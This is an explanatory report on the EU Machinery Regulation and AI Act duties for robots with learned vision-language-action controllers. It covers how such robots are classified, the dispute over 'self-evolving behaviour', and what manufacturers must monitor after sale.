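# Monitoring learned robot controllers after sale: duties under product safety law

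## Learned robot controllers and product safety law

A learned robot controller is a neural network that controls how a robot moves. Engineers train it, mostly on recordings of people steering a robot through a task and sometimes also by trial and error, instead of writing out its behaviour as instructions. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of the field, Kadam and Parsa (2026) describe robots with such controllers folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes.

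Product safety law sets conditions that a maker must meet before selling a machine, and it continues to bind the maker while customers use the machine. A robot sold in the European Union generally falls under the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Machinery law developed around machines that, apart from wear, behave in their tenth year much as they did when first tested. A machine with a learned controller is less certain to do so, which makes safety depend more on what the maker notices after the sale.

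### From camera images to motion

In a conventional factory robot, a programmer specifies each step, such as moving to a point, closing the gripper or waiting for a signal. To learn what the arm will do when a part is missing, someone can look for the line of code that handles missing parts, or find that there isn't one. A learned policy, the roboticists' term for a trained network that turns sensor readings into robot motion, has no such line. It consists of numerical weights, three to seven billion in most recent models according to Kadam and Parsa, which training has adjusted until the network's output resembles what the demonstrators did.

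Much of the current work concerns one kind of learned policy, the vision-language-action model. Its developers take a network already trained on images and text from the web and train it further to output robot actions, so that a user can instruct it in ordinary words. At each moment, the model receives an observation *o*, which consists of one or more camera images, the instruction, and usually the robot's joint positions. It outputs an action chunk *A* = (*a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*_H), a short sequence of *H* future actions. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) explains that an action may be a velocity for the gripper, a set of joint torques or a small change of pose, depending on the robot.

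Formally, the policy is a probability distribution π(*A* | *o*), and in many designs the software draws one chunk from it at random, so the same scene can lead to different motions on different runs. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a Stanford dissertation, notes that sampled actions can vary greatly from one moment to the next. Running the software again on a similar scene may therefore not reproduce the robot's motion during an accident, so an investigator needs the images, the instruction and the chunk from that moment.

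Policies work best in scenes that resemble their training data. According to Agia, changes in the shape, position or look of objects, the lighting, the surroundings, or even the wording of the instruction can impair their performance. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) measured some of these effects by running six released policies through simulated handling tasks. The four vision-language-action models among them succeeded 96.5 to 98.1% of the time in familiar scenes, but only 40 to 71% of the time when the camera view was changed.

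Changed lighting barely hurt some controllers, which still scored 94 to 97%, but this does not hold for every robot. In *ThinkingVLA* (2026), every method tested on real robots did notably worse under coloured light on two tasks that depend on picking out particular blocks. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) covers a wider range of disturbances, including delayed actions and distracting objects. Seven models that had succeeded 79 to 97% of the time in clean conditions dropped to between 40 and 63%. Blocking part of the view hurt them most, cutting their success rate to about a third of its normal level on average.

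Wang and colleagues did not test any disturbance that puts a person in the scene, which is the kind that matters most for safety law. In one of the few results involving people, Kadam and Parsa report that AsyncVLA, a navigation policy, reached its goal without a collision in 85% of trials among pedestrians. All these numbers measure task success, and they cannot be used as an injury rate because most failed tasks hurt nobody (the cup stays on the table, for example). They do make it hard to treat a good score in familiar conditions as evidence of how a controller will perform in unfamiliar ones.

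### The layers of a robot

A learned policy normally relies on conventional software to move the robot. The policy produces a chunk of actions, and a low-level motion controller carries them out, as *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) describes. The controller turns each action into motor commands and corrects small errors many times a second, whatever the purpose of the movement.

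The policy is slow by comparison. RT-2, the first vision-language-action model, ran at one to three cycles a second. Even when a policy makes three decisions a second, a person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers half a metre between decisions. Newer designs are faster; NVIDIA's GR00T N1, for example, computes a chunk of sixteen actions in about 64 milliseconds. The policy also does not always run on the robot. Every model in Kadam and Parsa's survey whose hardware is reported ran on a desktop or data-centre processor or in the cloud, and onboard computers appear only as the smaller half of a split system. An emergency stop that relied on a policy running elsewhere might have to wait for a wireless connection.

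Makers therefore usually rely on a separate layer of safety functions to protect people. The Machinery Regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure against a risk, and whose failure could increase that risk. Typical examples on a robot are limits on arm speed and contact force, a scanner that stops the machine when someone comes too close, and the emergency stop button. Engineers design these functions to a stated level of reliability, which is what "safety-rated" means, and give them priority over the policy. If the policy commands a fast swing towards a bystander, the safety layer slows or stops the arm without having to determine the reason for the command.

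That independence is the main reason a maker can defend selling a robot with an opaque policy. But the safety layer can't prevent harm that comes from the policy's choice of action. A cap on speed is the same whether the arm is holding a sponge or a kettle of boiling water, so a robot can pour the water over someone's hand while staying within every limit the safety layer enforces. The separation also breaks down if the maker gives a trained network a safety function, such as recognising people in camera images.

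### How EU product safety law works

EU machinery law states what a product must achieve but mostly doesn't specify how to engineer it. Under the Machinery Regulation, a machine may go on sale only if it meets the "essential health and safety requirements" in an annex to the law. It must meet them when customers install, maintain and use it properly, both for its intended purpose and under conditions "which can reasonably be foreseen".

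The manufacturer begins with a risk assessment, in which it sets the limits of the machine, including foreseeable misuse, identifies the hazards, and estimates how likely and how severe injuries could be. It then designs the hazards out or reduces the risk. It also compiles technical documentation and carries out a conformity assessment to show that the machine meets the requirements. For most machinery the manufacturer does this assessment itself. For certain listed categories, some of which involve machine-learned safety functions, it must bring in a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state. The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE marking on the machine. The marking is the manufacturer's own statement that the machine complies, and often no outside organisation has checked it.

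Requirements such as "reduce the risk" are too general to design from, so harmonised standards, which are European technical standards written at the Commission's request, fill in the detail. Once the Official Journal has cited a standard, products that follow it have a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers. According to a training presentation by DG GROW (2024), the Commission department for industry, following a standard is voluntary, but manufacturers who use another method must show for themselves that it is good enough. KAN's *Presumption of conformity*, guidance from a German body for workplace safety and standards, warns that even a cited standard may not cover every necessary aspect.

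There are few AI standards to follow yet. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* timeline, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for standards on high-risk AI systems. As of October 2026, they had published one, on quality management. The wider framework may also change. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes a planned "European product act" that would combine reviews of the EU's rules on standards, product legislation and market surveillance.

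Market surveillance is the part of the system that operates after the sale. Each member state has authorities that can examine a product they suspect is dangerous, order the company to correct it and, if the company does not, have it withdrawn from sale or recalled from users. Under the Machinery Regulation, if an authority finds that a machine presents a risk, it must require the company to remove the risk, withdraw the machine or recall it, even if the machine meets every essential requirement and has a valid CE marking.

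The law assigns these duties by role. The manufacturer is whoever makes the machine, or has it made, and sells it under its own name. A company that builds a robot for its own use also counts. A start-up that buys an arm, adds its own learned policy and sells the result under its own brand is therefore a manufacturer, even if it made none of the hardware. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, uses different terms. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name, while a deployer is the business that uses it. For a robot with a learned policy, the manufacturer and provider will often be the same company. The deployer is usually a different company, such as a warehouse operator. Evidence of failures accumulates at the deployer's premises, so a manufacturer that wants to learn from them has to arrange access to it.

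The Machinery Regulation contains a few provisions on machine-learned behaviour, but it does not yet contain requirements written for high-risk AI systems, which the AI Act places under its strictest product rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took machinery out of the AI Act's main regime, obliges the European Commission to add such requirements to the Machinery Regulation. The risks that the 2026 regulation treats as inherent to AI systems include unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness and a lack of transparency.

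| Date | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 27 July 2026 | Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 enters into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies |
| 2 August 2028 | Latest date for the new AI requirements for machinery to apply |

### Why assessment before sale is not enough

Testing before sale is poor at finding rare failures. Wang and colleagues ran each policy through 6,000 trials in familiar scenes, a large number for the field, and even the best one failed more than a hundred times. Suppose a better policy had passed all 6,000. If the trials were independent and resembled real use, a tester could say with 95% confidence only that the policy fails less than about once in 2,000 attempts. At that rate, a hundred robots each doing a thousand tasks a day would fail a total of fifty times a day. The trials could not show whether any of those failures would injure someone, because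 such failures might be a thousand times rarer than a failure to pick up a cup.

New sites add a different difficulty, because a manufacturer tests in its own laboratory and perhaps at a few customers' premises, then sells to places with other cameras, floors, objects and people. Agia argues that some failure modes may be "difficult or impossible for system designers to anticipate beforehand", and that a policy in real use will eventually encounter situations in which it goes wrong, however much data it was trained on. This fits poorly with a legal test based on what a manufacturer could reasonably foresee, but it does not make such failures legally unforeseeable. Given the published results on moved cameras and blocked views, a manufacturer can hardly claim that it could not foresee someone bumping a camera. It cannot predict how the robot will then move, or which small change at which customer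 will cause a failure.

The assessment before sale covers the policy as it was at that time, and manufacturers have good reason to update it. Kadam and Parsa describe RECAP, a training method that learns from a robot's own attempts and experts' corrections as well as from demonstrations. On the hardest of its laundry, espresso and box-assembly tasks, it more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. NVIDIA released four versions of its GR00T N1 model between March 2025 and the summer of 2026, changing the underlying vision-language network each time. An engineer can often confine a change in a written program to one function and test around it, but retraining adjusts weights that the policy uses for many tasks at once. A version that folds shirts better may therefore handle glasses worse, and the manufacturer needs new evidence to find out whether it does.

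The Machinery Regulation requires the risk assessment to include hazards from a machine's "self-evolving behaviour", but only if the manufacturer intended the evolution and could foresee the hazards at the time of sale. To find other hazards, the manufacturer depends on what it learns from robots already in use. What does the law require it to record and detect in those robots, and can current monitoring methods detect it reliably and early enough to prevent harm?

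## Which EU rules apply to a given robot

What a manufacturer must record, watch for and report after the sale depends on how EU law classifies the robot. The classification turns mostly on which parts of the robot protect people, and much less on how capable or unpredictable the robot is. A manufacturer can work it out by answering five questions in order:

1. Is the robot machinery, or does an exclusion cover it?
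2. Does any machine-learned part perform a safety function?
3. If so, does that part show "self-evolving behaviour"?
4. Does the AI Act make any AI system in the robot high-risk because of its role in product safety?
5. Does the robot run software for one of the sensitive uses that the AI Act lists separately?

Suppose a manufacturer sells a fleet of 500 two-armed mobile robots, and each robot runs 4,000 hours a year. In version A, a learned policy moves the arms, and conventional certified functions protect people. In version B, the protective function is itself learned. A neural network detects people in camera images and stops the robot when someone comes too close. Version C is for the home. In each case the fleet runs two million hours a year, so a failure that occurs once in 100,000 hours will happen about twenty times a year.

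### Is the robot machinery?

The Machinery Regulation defines machinery as an assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves, with a drive system other than human or animal effort and a specific application. The definition does not mention robots, but Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, compares it with an international standard's definition of a robot and concludes that robots will regularly meet the Regulation's definition.

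An assembly "missing only the uploading of the software" for its planned application is still machinery, so the law still applies to a company that ships a robot without software and lets customers download the policy. A bare arm that cannot yet perform any specific application is "partly completed machinery", and the essential requirements apply to it only where they are relevant.

The regulation excludes machines designed for temporary research use in laboratories or for military or police purposes. A pilot project in a customer's warehouse is not laboratory use, so a start-up can't treat its first commercial deployments as research. The regulation also excludes household appliances for domestic use if the EU's directives on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them, which matters for version C.

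### Does machine learning protect people?

Annex I of the Machinery Regulation lists the products that need closer assessment. For a product in Part A, the manufacturer must involve a notified body, which examines the design, approves the manufacturer's quality system or checks each unit. For a product in Part B, the manufacturer may do the assessment itself only if it has followed harmonised standards that are specific to that category and cover every relevant requirement. If the product is in neither part, the manufacturer assesses it alone.

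Most entries are well-known dangerous machines such as circular saws, presses and vehicle lifts, and there is no entry for robots. Two entries in Part A concern machine learning. Item 5 covers safety components that a supplier sells separately, and item 6 covers systems that a manufacturer builds into its own machine. Both apply only to components or systems with "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions".

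The last three words keep most learned policies off the list. A policy that folds towels does not carry out a protective measure, even if its mistakes could hurt someone. It is also not a safety component under the Machinery Regulation, because the definition excludes parts that a machine needs in order to work, and the robot cannot work without its policy.

Whether a part performs a safety function depends heavily on what its maker intends. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which interpret the AI Act, that intention is judged from the instructions, technical documentation and sales material. A claim in a brochure that the robot's AI "keeps your staff safe" would therefore be evidence that the maker intends the AI to perform a safety function. The guidelines' examples of safety functions include triggering a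 safe stop, preventing start-up after abnormal behaviour, and detecting abnormal behaviour that may lead to harm.

The last example matters for runtime monitors, which are software that watches a policy while it acts and raises an alarm when failure seems likely. Many of these monitors are neural networks. If the manufacturer of version A adds one to prevent injuries, the monitor performs a safety function and may need a notified body's approval. The same software probably wouldn't need approval if the manufacturer added it only to detect dropped towels. This gives manufacturers a reason to present a monitor as quality control, or to leave it out.

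Even when a notified body is involved, it does not examine the whole robot. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery explains in its *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) that an assessment under item 6 covers only the embedded system, not the complete machine (sheet CNB/M/00.513). In version B, a notified body would examine the network that detects people, but the arms and the policy that moves them would remain the manufacturer's own responsibility.

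### What counts as "self-evolving"?

Neither CNB/M/00.513 nor the Machinery Regulation explains what makes a system self-evolving. Engineers usually train a network before the sale and then freeze it, so that its weights stay the same until the manufacturer sends an update. It is unclear whether a frozen network counts as self-evolving.

The narrow reading excludes systems that cannot learn or develop and systems whose training is already complete. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) presented this view in slides on the regulation. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* likewise treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as two separate properties.

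The Machinery Regulation's wording supports the view that "self-evolving" describes only machines that keep learning after sale. Annex I refers to "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and "self-evolving" would be redundant if it covered every trained network. The preamble describes machinery that "can learn to perform new actions", and the rule on risk assessment refers to an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour over its lifecycle. Both passages fit a machine that changes after sale better than one that stopped learning before it.

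The broad reading covers any trained model, including pre-trained networks and policies that engineers trained by trial and error and then froze. Intertek's *Embracing a safety-first approach that addresses the inherent complexities of AI systems* (2025), an article from a certification company, argues that the regulation is concerned with what a system can do, regardless of when it learned to do it. DTI, whose certification arm is a Danish notified body, seems to share this view. Its *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions* gives a safety camera that detects people around robots as an example of self-evolving behaviour, and such cameras normally run frozen networks.

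Both companies sell assessments, so they stand to gain from the broad reading, but the argument for it is serious. As Mahler notes, the regulation's preamble justifies the stricter rules by "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity". A frozen network is just as opaque as one that keeps learning, and depends just as much on its data. Under the narrow reading, items 5 and 6 would also cover almost nothing, since few manufacturers would let a safety function keep learning at a customer's site. Still, lawmakers may have wanted to single out that rare practice, and Mahler mostly takes the term to mean machines that learn by themselves.

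The wording favours the narrow reading and the stated reasons favour the broad one. Neither deals well with a common arrangement in which the robots send data to the manufacturer, which retrains the network and distributes a new version every month. No single robot learns anything, but the behaviour of the fleet keeps changing as a result of its own experience. (Whether such an update is a "substantial modification" that requires a new assessment is a separate matter.)

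Official guidance has not settled the dispute. The European Commission and a group of experts are writing a guide to the regulation. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) recorded a "wide variety of positions" on AI safety functions. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, an article that follows the drafting, reports that the first draft chapters, released on 19 October 2026, cover protection against corruption of control systems, seating and restraints, vibrations, and overhead power lines. As of November, the editorial group had not fully approved its text on AI safety functions.

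Even a finished chapter of the guide would not be legally binding. The draft minutes of an April meeting, *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (European Commission, 2026), describe the guide as "purely supportive and non-binding". In a discussion of seat belts at the same meeting, member states warned that courts would ultimately follow the legal text.

A manufacturer has to choose between the broad and narrow readings before the regulation applies on 20 January 2027. For a learned function that protects people, assuming the broad reading and using a notified body is the safer choice. If that reading is wrong, the manufacturer has paid for an assessment it did not need. A manufacturer that wrongly assumes the narrow reading has sold 500 robots without a mandatory assessment, and an authority may order it to correct this.

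The dispute also affects version A, although no notified body is involved there, because some of the essential requirements apply to self-evolving machinery whether or not the learned part performs a safety function. Under the Machinery Regulation, such a machine must, where relevant, respond to people appropriately and tell operators what it is going to do and why. Mahler adds that it must stay within its defined task and movement space. On the broad reading, the manufacturer of version A would have to meet these requirements for a policy with billions of weights. Announcing the next movement is feasible, but explaining truthfully why the network produced it is much harder.

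### What the 2026 amendment moved

The AI Act's own Annex I lists EU product laws in two sections. For high-risk systems in products under Section A, the AI Act's requirements apply directly, alongside the product law. For those under Section B, most of the AI Act does not apply, and the product law is supposed to incorporate the Act's requirements. Machinery was in Section A until July 2026, when Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved it to Section B to avoid overlapping rules.

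As a result, under Article 2(2) of the AI Act, only a few provisions now apply directly to high-risk AI systems in machinery, and none of them requires the maker of a warehouse robot to do any monitoring. Article 6(1) sets out which systems are high-risk. Article 60a lets member states permit tests under real-world conditions, and Articles 102 to 112 contain amendments to other laws, transitional rules and a duty on the Commission to review the Act. The articles on regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised test environments, will apply once machinery law has incorporated the AI Act's requirements.

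The move also made some recent guidance out of date. Sheet CNB/M/00.514 from the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery explains when a notified body for machinery may check compliance with the AI Act. It relies on Article 43(3) of the Act, which covers products under Section A and so no longer applies to machinery.

Article 6(1) remains important because the machinery requirements that the Commission must have in force by August 2028 will cover only the AI systems that Article 6(1) classifies as high-risk. The exemption in Article 2(2) does not apply to other AI systems, so they stay subject to the AI Act's general rules, such as the duty to support AI literacy among staff.

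### Can a learned policy be high-risk?

Article 6(1) sets two conditions. The AI system must be a safety component of a product that one of the listed laws covers, or be such a product itself. That law must also require a third-party conformity assessment for the product.

Article 3(14) of the AI Act defines a safety component more broadly than machinery law does. A component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function, or if its failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety, or property. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended the definition, keeping both alternatives and adding that a component fulfils a safety function when its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate such risks.

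Recital 7 of the amending regulation explains what a safety function is, so it concerns only the first alternative. It says that systems intended solely for purposes such as user assistance, performance optimisation, automation or convenience do not fulfil a safety function. Moving boxes or folding laundry is automation, so the recital appears to exclude learned policies for these tasks from the first alternative, but they could still qualify under the second. A recital also cannot override the articles of a law.

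Article 6(1a) makes the same idea binding. AI systems used solely for "non-safety related aspects" of automation, convenience and similar purposes are not safety components. Article 6(1b) overrides this exemption, so a system whose failure would endanger health and safety does count as a safety component. If a policy's failure could make a robot arm hit someone, its maker cannot rely on the exemption. Article 6(1b) does not mention property, however, so a policy that can only break dishes may still be exempt.

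The European Commission's draft guidelines support this reading, although they date from May 2026 and interpret the earlier wording. In one of their examples, a system that times the closing of lift doors can be a safety component because a malfunction could injure passengers, even though its purpose may be efficiency. Another example is a system that aims agricultural sprays and might fail to account for people nearby. Under the guidelines, failure includes wrong outputs, gradual drift and late responses, but the danger must be more than theoretical.

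Version A's manufacturer could reply that the robot's certified speed limits, force limits and scanner would stop the arm before a bad decision hurt anyone. The guidelines leave some room for that argument. They treat an AI system that optimises a gas appliance as a safety component if the product's design means that a failure could cause a fire, an explosion or carbon monoxide, so independent protection should count. The argument is strong for towels but fails for the kettle of boiling water, where such limits offer no protection.

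Even then, the policy is not high-risk, because it does not meet the second condition. The Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment only for the products in its Annex I. A two-armed mobile robot is not among them, and item 6 covers a learned system only if it ensures a safety function. The AI Act's definition of a safety component is broader, because it also includes components whose failure would cause harm. A policy that could make a robot scald someone can therefore be a safety component under the AI Act without being subject to the requirements for high-risk systems.

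The draft guidelines widen the second condition somewhat. Under them, products in Part B of the machinery list meet it even when the manufacturer follows harmonised standards and does the assessment itself, because the law subjects those products to enhanced scrutiny before sale. A robot outside both parts of the list, such as version A, receives no such scrutiny, so the guidelines do not bring it into scope.

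The Commission may add a category to the list by delegated act if it presents a serious inherent potential risk. It must place the category in Part A if, for example, harmonised standards are lacking or existing methods of risk assessment are uncertain. Learned policies could well meet both of these conditions for Part A. The Commission must consider known accidents and "serious close calls" when it assesses the risk, so the case for adding learned policies would depend partly on incidents that someone had noticed and recorded.

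### Uses that bring the AI Act back

The AI Act also classifies systems by their use. Annex III lists sensitive areas such as biometric identification, employment and migration control. The rules for high-risk systems in these areas apply from 2 December 2027. The exemption for machinery covers only systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1), so a system that is high-risk because of Annex III must meet the Act's requirements in full.

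Mahler points out that these rules apply to the software, whether it runs on a robot or a laptop, and that the software is assessed separately from the machine. Suppose a warehouse operator wants version A's cameras to measure how fast each employee works, and the manufacturer supplies software for this. Annex III covers monitoring and evaluating workers, so that software would be high-risk, while the policy moving the arms would not. If the software were designed to infer employees' emotions, the AI Act would generally prohibit it.

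### The three versions

| Version | Does machinery law apply? | Is outside assessment mandatory? | Is there a high-risk AI system under Article 6(1)? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: learned policy, conventional protection | Yes | No | No |
| B: learned person detection, built in-house | Yes | Broad reading: yes, for the detector. Narrow reading: probably not | Broad reading: the detector. Narrow reading: probably none |
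| B: learned person detection, bought separately | Yes | Yes, for the supplier, unless the narrow reading holds and harmonised standards cover everything | Yes, the detector |
| C: home version | No, if it is a household appliance | Not for safety | Probably not |

Both industrial versions need a way to deal with people and obstacles. Mahler explains that autonomous mobile machinery must either stay in a specified zone or detect obstacles. Version A's manufacturer can buy a certified laser scanner and handle the rest of the assessment itself. Version B's manufacturer may prefer cameras because they can show a hand reaching across a table, while a typical safety scanner scans only a thin horizontal slice of the room.

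Version B's detector is clearly a safety component under the AI Act. The draft guidelines give almost the same example, a vision system that detects people in a robot cell and triggers a stop. If the manufacturer developed the detector itself, whether it is high-risk depends on the meaning of "self-evolving". On the broad reading, item 6 applies, so a notified body must assess the detector, which makes it high-risk.

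On the narrow reading, a frozen detector falls outside item 6. Part B includes "protective devices designed to detect the presence of persons" but, unlike item 6, does not mention devices built into a machine. Taken literally, the regulation would then let the manufacturer assess its own detector, with no outside check on the network that stops the arm from hitting people. An authority might well reject the narrow reading because this result is so odd.

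The choice between the broad and narrow readings matters less for a detector sold separately. Such a detector falls in Part A on the broad reading and Part B on the narrow one, but the draft guidelines treat it as high-risk either way. In Part B, the supplier could avoid a notified body only by using harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. In April 2026, according to the European Commission's minutes, reviewers were still checking about 670 existing standards against the new regulation, and the Commission planned to restrict those that did not cover new requirements such as AI safety. Few suppliers of learned detectors are likely to have harmonised standards that cover all the requirements by January 2027.

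Version B also contains a learned policy, and its status is less clear than in version A. If the detector needs third-party assessment, one could argue that the robot as a product now does too, which would make the policy high-risk as well whenever its failure would endanger people. Item 6 supports the opposite reading, because it requires assessment "in respect only of those systems" that ensure safety functions, and so does CNB/M/00.513. But neither text settles how the AI Act applies, and the draft guidelines do not discuss a machine with two AI systems of this kind.

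Version C may fall outside machinery law. The Machinery Regulation does not define "household appliance", so it is unclear whether the term covers a mobile robot with two arms. Such a robot may do the work of a washing machine and a vacuum cleaner, but its hazards are closer to those of an industrial arm. If it is an appliance for domestic use and has Wi-Fi, the Radio Equipment Directive applies instead of the Machinery Regulation, and items 5 and 6 do not apply, even if the robot relies on a learned detector to avoid hitting a child.

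The Radio Equipment Directive is still in Section A of the AI Act's list, so the AI Act would apply directly to a high-risk system in version C. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission says that consumer products can be high-risk, but it expects most AI in smart home appliances not to be. Its examples are thermostats, washing machines and televisions, whose failures mostly cause inconvenience. A robot that carries hot pans is more dangerous, and its policy could easily be a safety component.

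The second condition again excludes Version C. According to the guidelines, the directive lets manufacturers assess safety themselves without following harmonised standards. Under the new Article 6(1c) of the amended AI Act, outside assessment does not count if a product needs it only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. Version C must still be safe under the radio equipment rules and general consumer law, but no independent body has to check its learned parts before it enters a home.

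If the manufacturer markets the same robot to hotels and care homes, the robot is no longer an appliance for domestic use and becomes machinery, which raises the same questions as versions A and B. Injuries in homes may also have less influence on the law than injuries at work. The Commission has ordered a study of accidents with high-risk machinery, but according to its minutes, the data concentrate on workplaces because the European Injury Database's structure was incompatible with the study's other sources.

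## What EU law requires the manufacturer to monitor

From 20 January 2027, Article 10(4) of the Machinery Regulation sets the basic duty to monitor machines after sale, which is the same for a robot with a learned policy as for a circular saw. "When deemed appropriate" in view of the risks, a manufacturer must test samples of the machines it has supplied and investigate the results. "If necessary", it must keep a register of complaints, recalls and machines that do not conform to the regulation, and tell its distributors about this monitoring.

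Sample testing works well for faults that arise in production, because a few units from a bad batch will reveal a weak weld. But every robot in a fleet can run the same learned policy, so a robot brought back to the manufacturer's laboratory will behave much as the prototype did before the sale. To learn much about the policy from sample tests, the manufacturer would have to run them at customers' sites.

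The register contains only what someone complained about, and a worker who sees a robot drop a cup may pick it up without reporting it. The register also shows the number of complaints but not the rate per hour of use. Twenty complaints about the example fleet of 500 robots would be a lower rate if the fleet ran two million hours than if it ran fewer because half the robots stood idle, and Article 10(4) does not require the manufacturer to know how many hours the fleet ran. It also does not require a written monitoring plan, data from robots in use or any measure of performance.

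Article 10(4) also does not specify who decides whether testing is appropriate. In practice the manufacturer decides first, and an authority may disagree later. The manufacturer of a robot with a learned policy would have trouble defending a decision to do no testing, given the published results on how such policies perform when a camera is moved.

Article 10(9) gives manufacturers an incentive to limit monitoring. A manufacturer with "reason to believe" that a machine does not conform must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it, and must inform the authorities if the machine presents a risk. A manufacturer that collects little data will seldom have such a reason before a complaint or an accident.

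If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer has a similar duty to test samples and keep a register. The importer may have to test a learned controller whose training data and internal logs it has never seen.

### What the AI Act asks for

Article 72 of the AI Act is much more demanding. The provider of a high-risk AI system must set up and document a post-market monitoring system that is proportionate to the technology and its risks. The provider must use it to "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data may come from deployers or other sources, and must let the provider judge whether the AI system still meets the Act's technical requirements, such as those on accuracy and robustness. The Act defines the purpose of monitoring as identifying any need for immediate corrective or preventive action.

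The provider must actively monitor the system rather than wait for complaints. If a robot works for ten years, the provider has to monitor it for all ten, even if the model went out of production after three. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. In version B, for example, a policy update could make the robot carry larger boxes that block the detector's view.

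The monitoring system must follow a written plan that forms part of the technical documentation, so an authority can compare what the provider did with what it had planned. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 requires the Commission to publish guidance on the plan, including a template, by 2 September 2027. The template will be voluntary because the regulation removed the Commission's power to impose a binding one. The regulation's preamble describes this change as added flexibility for providers. A voluntary template will also make results harder to compare if one company counts failures per task and another per hour.

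Article 17 of the AI Act requires the provider to have a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures for the company's safety work. The procedures cover testing, data management, post-market monitoring and incident reporting, and state which managers and staff are responsible for what. The provider must monitor performance, but the Act does not specify what share of failures it must detect or how soon.

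### How these duties reach machinery

Articles 17 and 72 of the AI Act do not apply directly to machinery, so the Commission must bring in their content through delegated acts. Under Article 3 of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, these acts must add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its Articles 17, 19 (keeping logs), 72 and 73 (reporting serious incidents). The delegated acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act.

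The new monitoring duty would apply to version B's detector, at least on the broad reading of "self-evolving". Version A's policy, which is not high-risk, would still fall under Article 10(4).

The word "reflected" is imprecise. The Machinery Regulation also applies in Northern Ireland, and a British government memorandum in the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) suggests that the wording may let the Commission adapt the AI Act's requirements to the machinery sector. The French occupational risk body EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) likewise concludes that the effect will depend on the exact content of the delegated acts. As of early December 2026, no draft appears to be public.

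The Commission will have to work out how to fit monitoring into Annex III, which contains essential health and safety requirements. The Machinery Regulation defines these as provisions on the "design and construction" of products. A limit on the force of an arm fits that definition, but a duty to analyse field data for ten years applies to the company rather than the machine. The Commission could require each robot to come with a monitoring plan and the means of supplying data, which an authority can check at the time of sale, but a manufacturer could then comply with a good plan that it never carries out. If the Commission writes a continuing duty instead, it will need to make clear whether a robot stops conforming to the regulation when its manufacturer stops monitoring it.

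Article 63 of the AI Act, as amended, lets many small companies meet parts of the quality management duty in a simplified way. But Article 63 is not on the list of articles that the delegated acts must reflect, so a robotics start-up cannot yet count on being allowed to do this.

Once the Commission adopts a delegated act, the European Parliament and the Council have two months to object and can extend this by another two. To be sure of meeting the deadline, the Commission would have to adopt the act by early April 2028. Manufacturers will probably learn of its likely content sooner, because the Commission has to consult experts. According to IBF Solutions, the Commission drafts such acts with help from the Expert Group on Machinery, which includes member states, industry associations, standards bodies and notified bodies.

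### The interval before August 2028

From 20 January 2027 to 2 August 2028, Article 10(4) will be the only general monitoring duty in machinery law. If the whole version B fleet started work on the first day, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 hours would happen about thirty times in that period.

Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, until machinery law has its own AI standards, a high-risk system that complies with the AI Act's harmonised standards is presumed to conform to Annex III's requirements for high-risk AI. This presumption will cover little until the delegated act applies, because Annex III will have no requirements written for high-risk AI before then. The one AI standard published by October 2026, on quality management, could still help a manufacturer set up its procedures early.

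Robots sold during the interval may never come under the new duty. According to the Machinery Regulation's preamble, machines should meet the essential requirements when they go on sale or into service. Requirements added in August 2028 would therefore normally apply only to robots sold from then on. Unless the Commission provides otherwise, a robot sold in 2027 could stay in use well into the 2030s under Article 10(4) alone.

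### No matching duty for customers

The list of AI Act articles that machinery law must reflect does not include Article 26, which sets duties for deployers. According to the European Commission's summary of Article 26, deployers must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and inform the provider and authorities of risks or incidents. An employer must also tell workers and their representatives that it is using the system.

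Much of the information a provider needs under Article 72 comes through Article 26. Warehouse staff may learn to keep away from a robot because it swings its arm wide near the packing table, and the warehouse operator may know this for months before the manufacturer does. Under the AI Act, the operator would have to watch for such problems and pass on relevant information. Machinery law may require the manufacturer to analyse data without requiring the operator to provide it.

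The omission probably arises because the Machinery Regulation places its duties on manufacturers, their representatives, importers and distributors, not on businesses that merely use a machine. Article 5 lets member states set rules to protect workers who use machinery. A government could use it to require employers to report robot failures, but manufacturers might then receive good data from some countries and none from others. Without such a rule, manufacturers have to obtain the data by contract.

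### The dispute over the transfer

Legislators moved machinery out of the AI Act's main regime mainly to avoid overlapping rules. According to EUROGIP, a manufacturer might have needed one assessment for an AI safety component and another for the machine containing it under the old arrangement. At two meetings in Belfast, businesses told British officials that their main concern was having to comply with several sets of rules. The Department for the Economy reports that industry received the change well.

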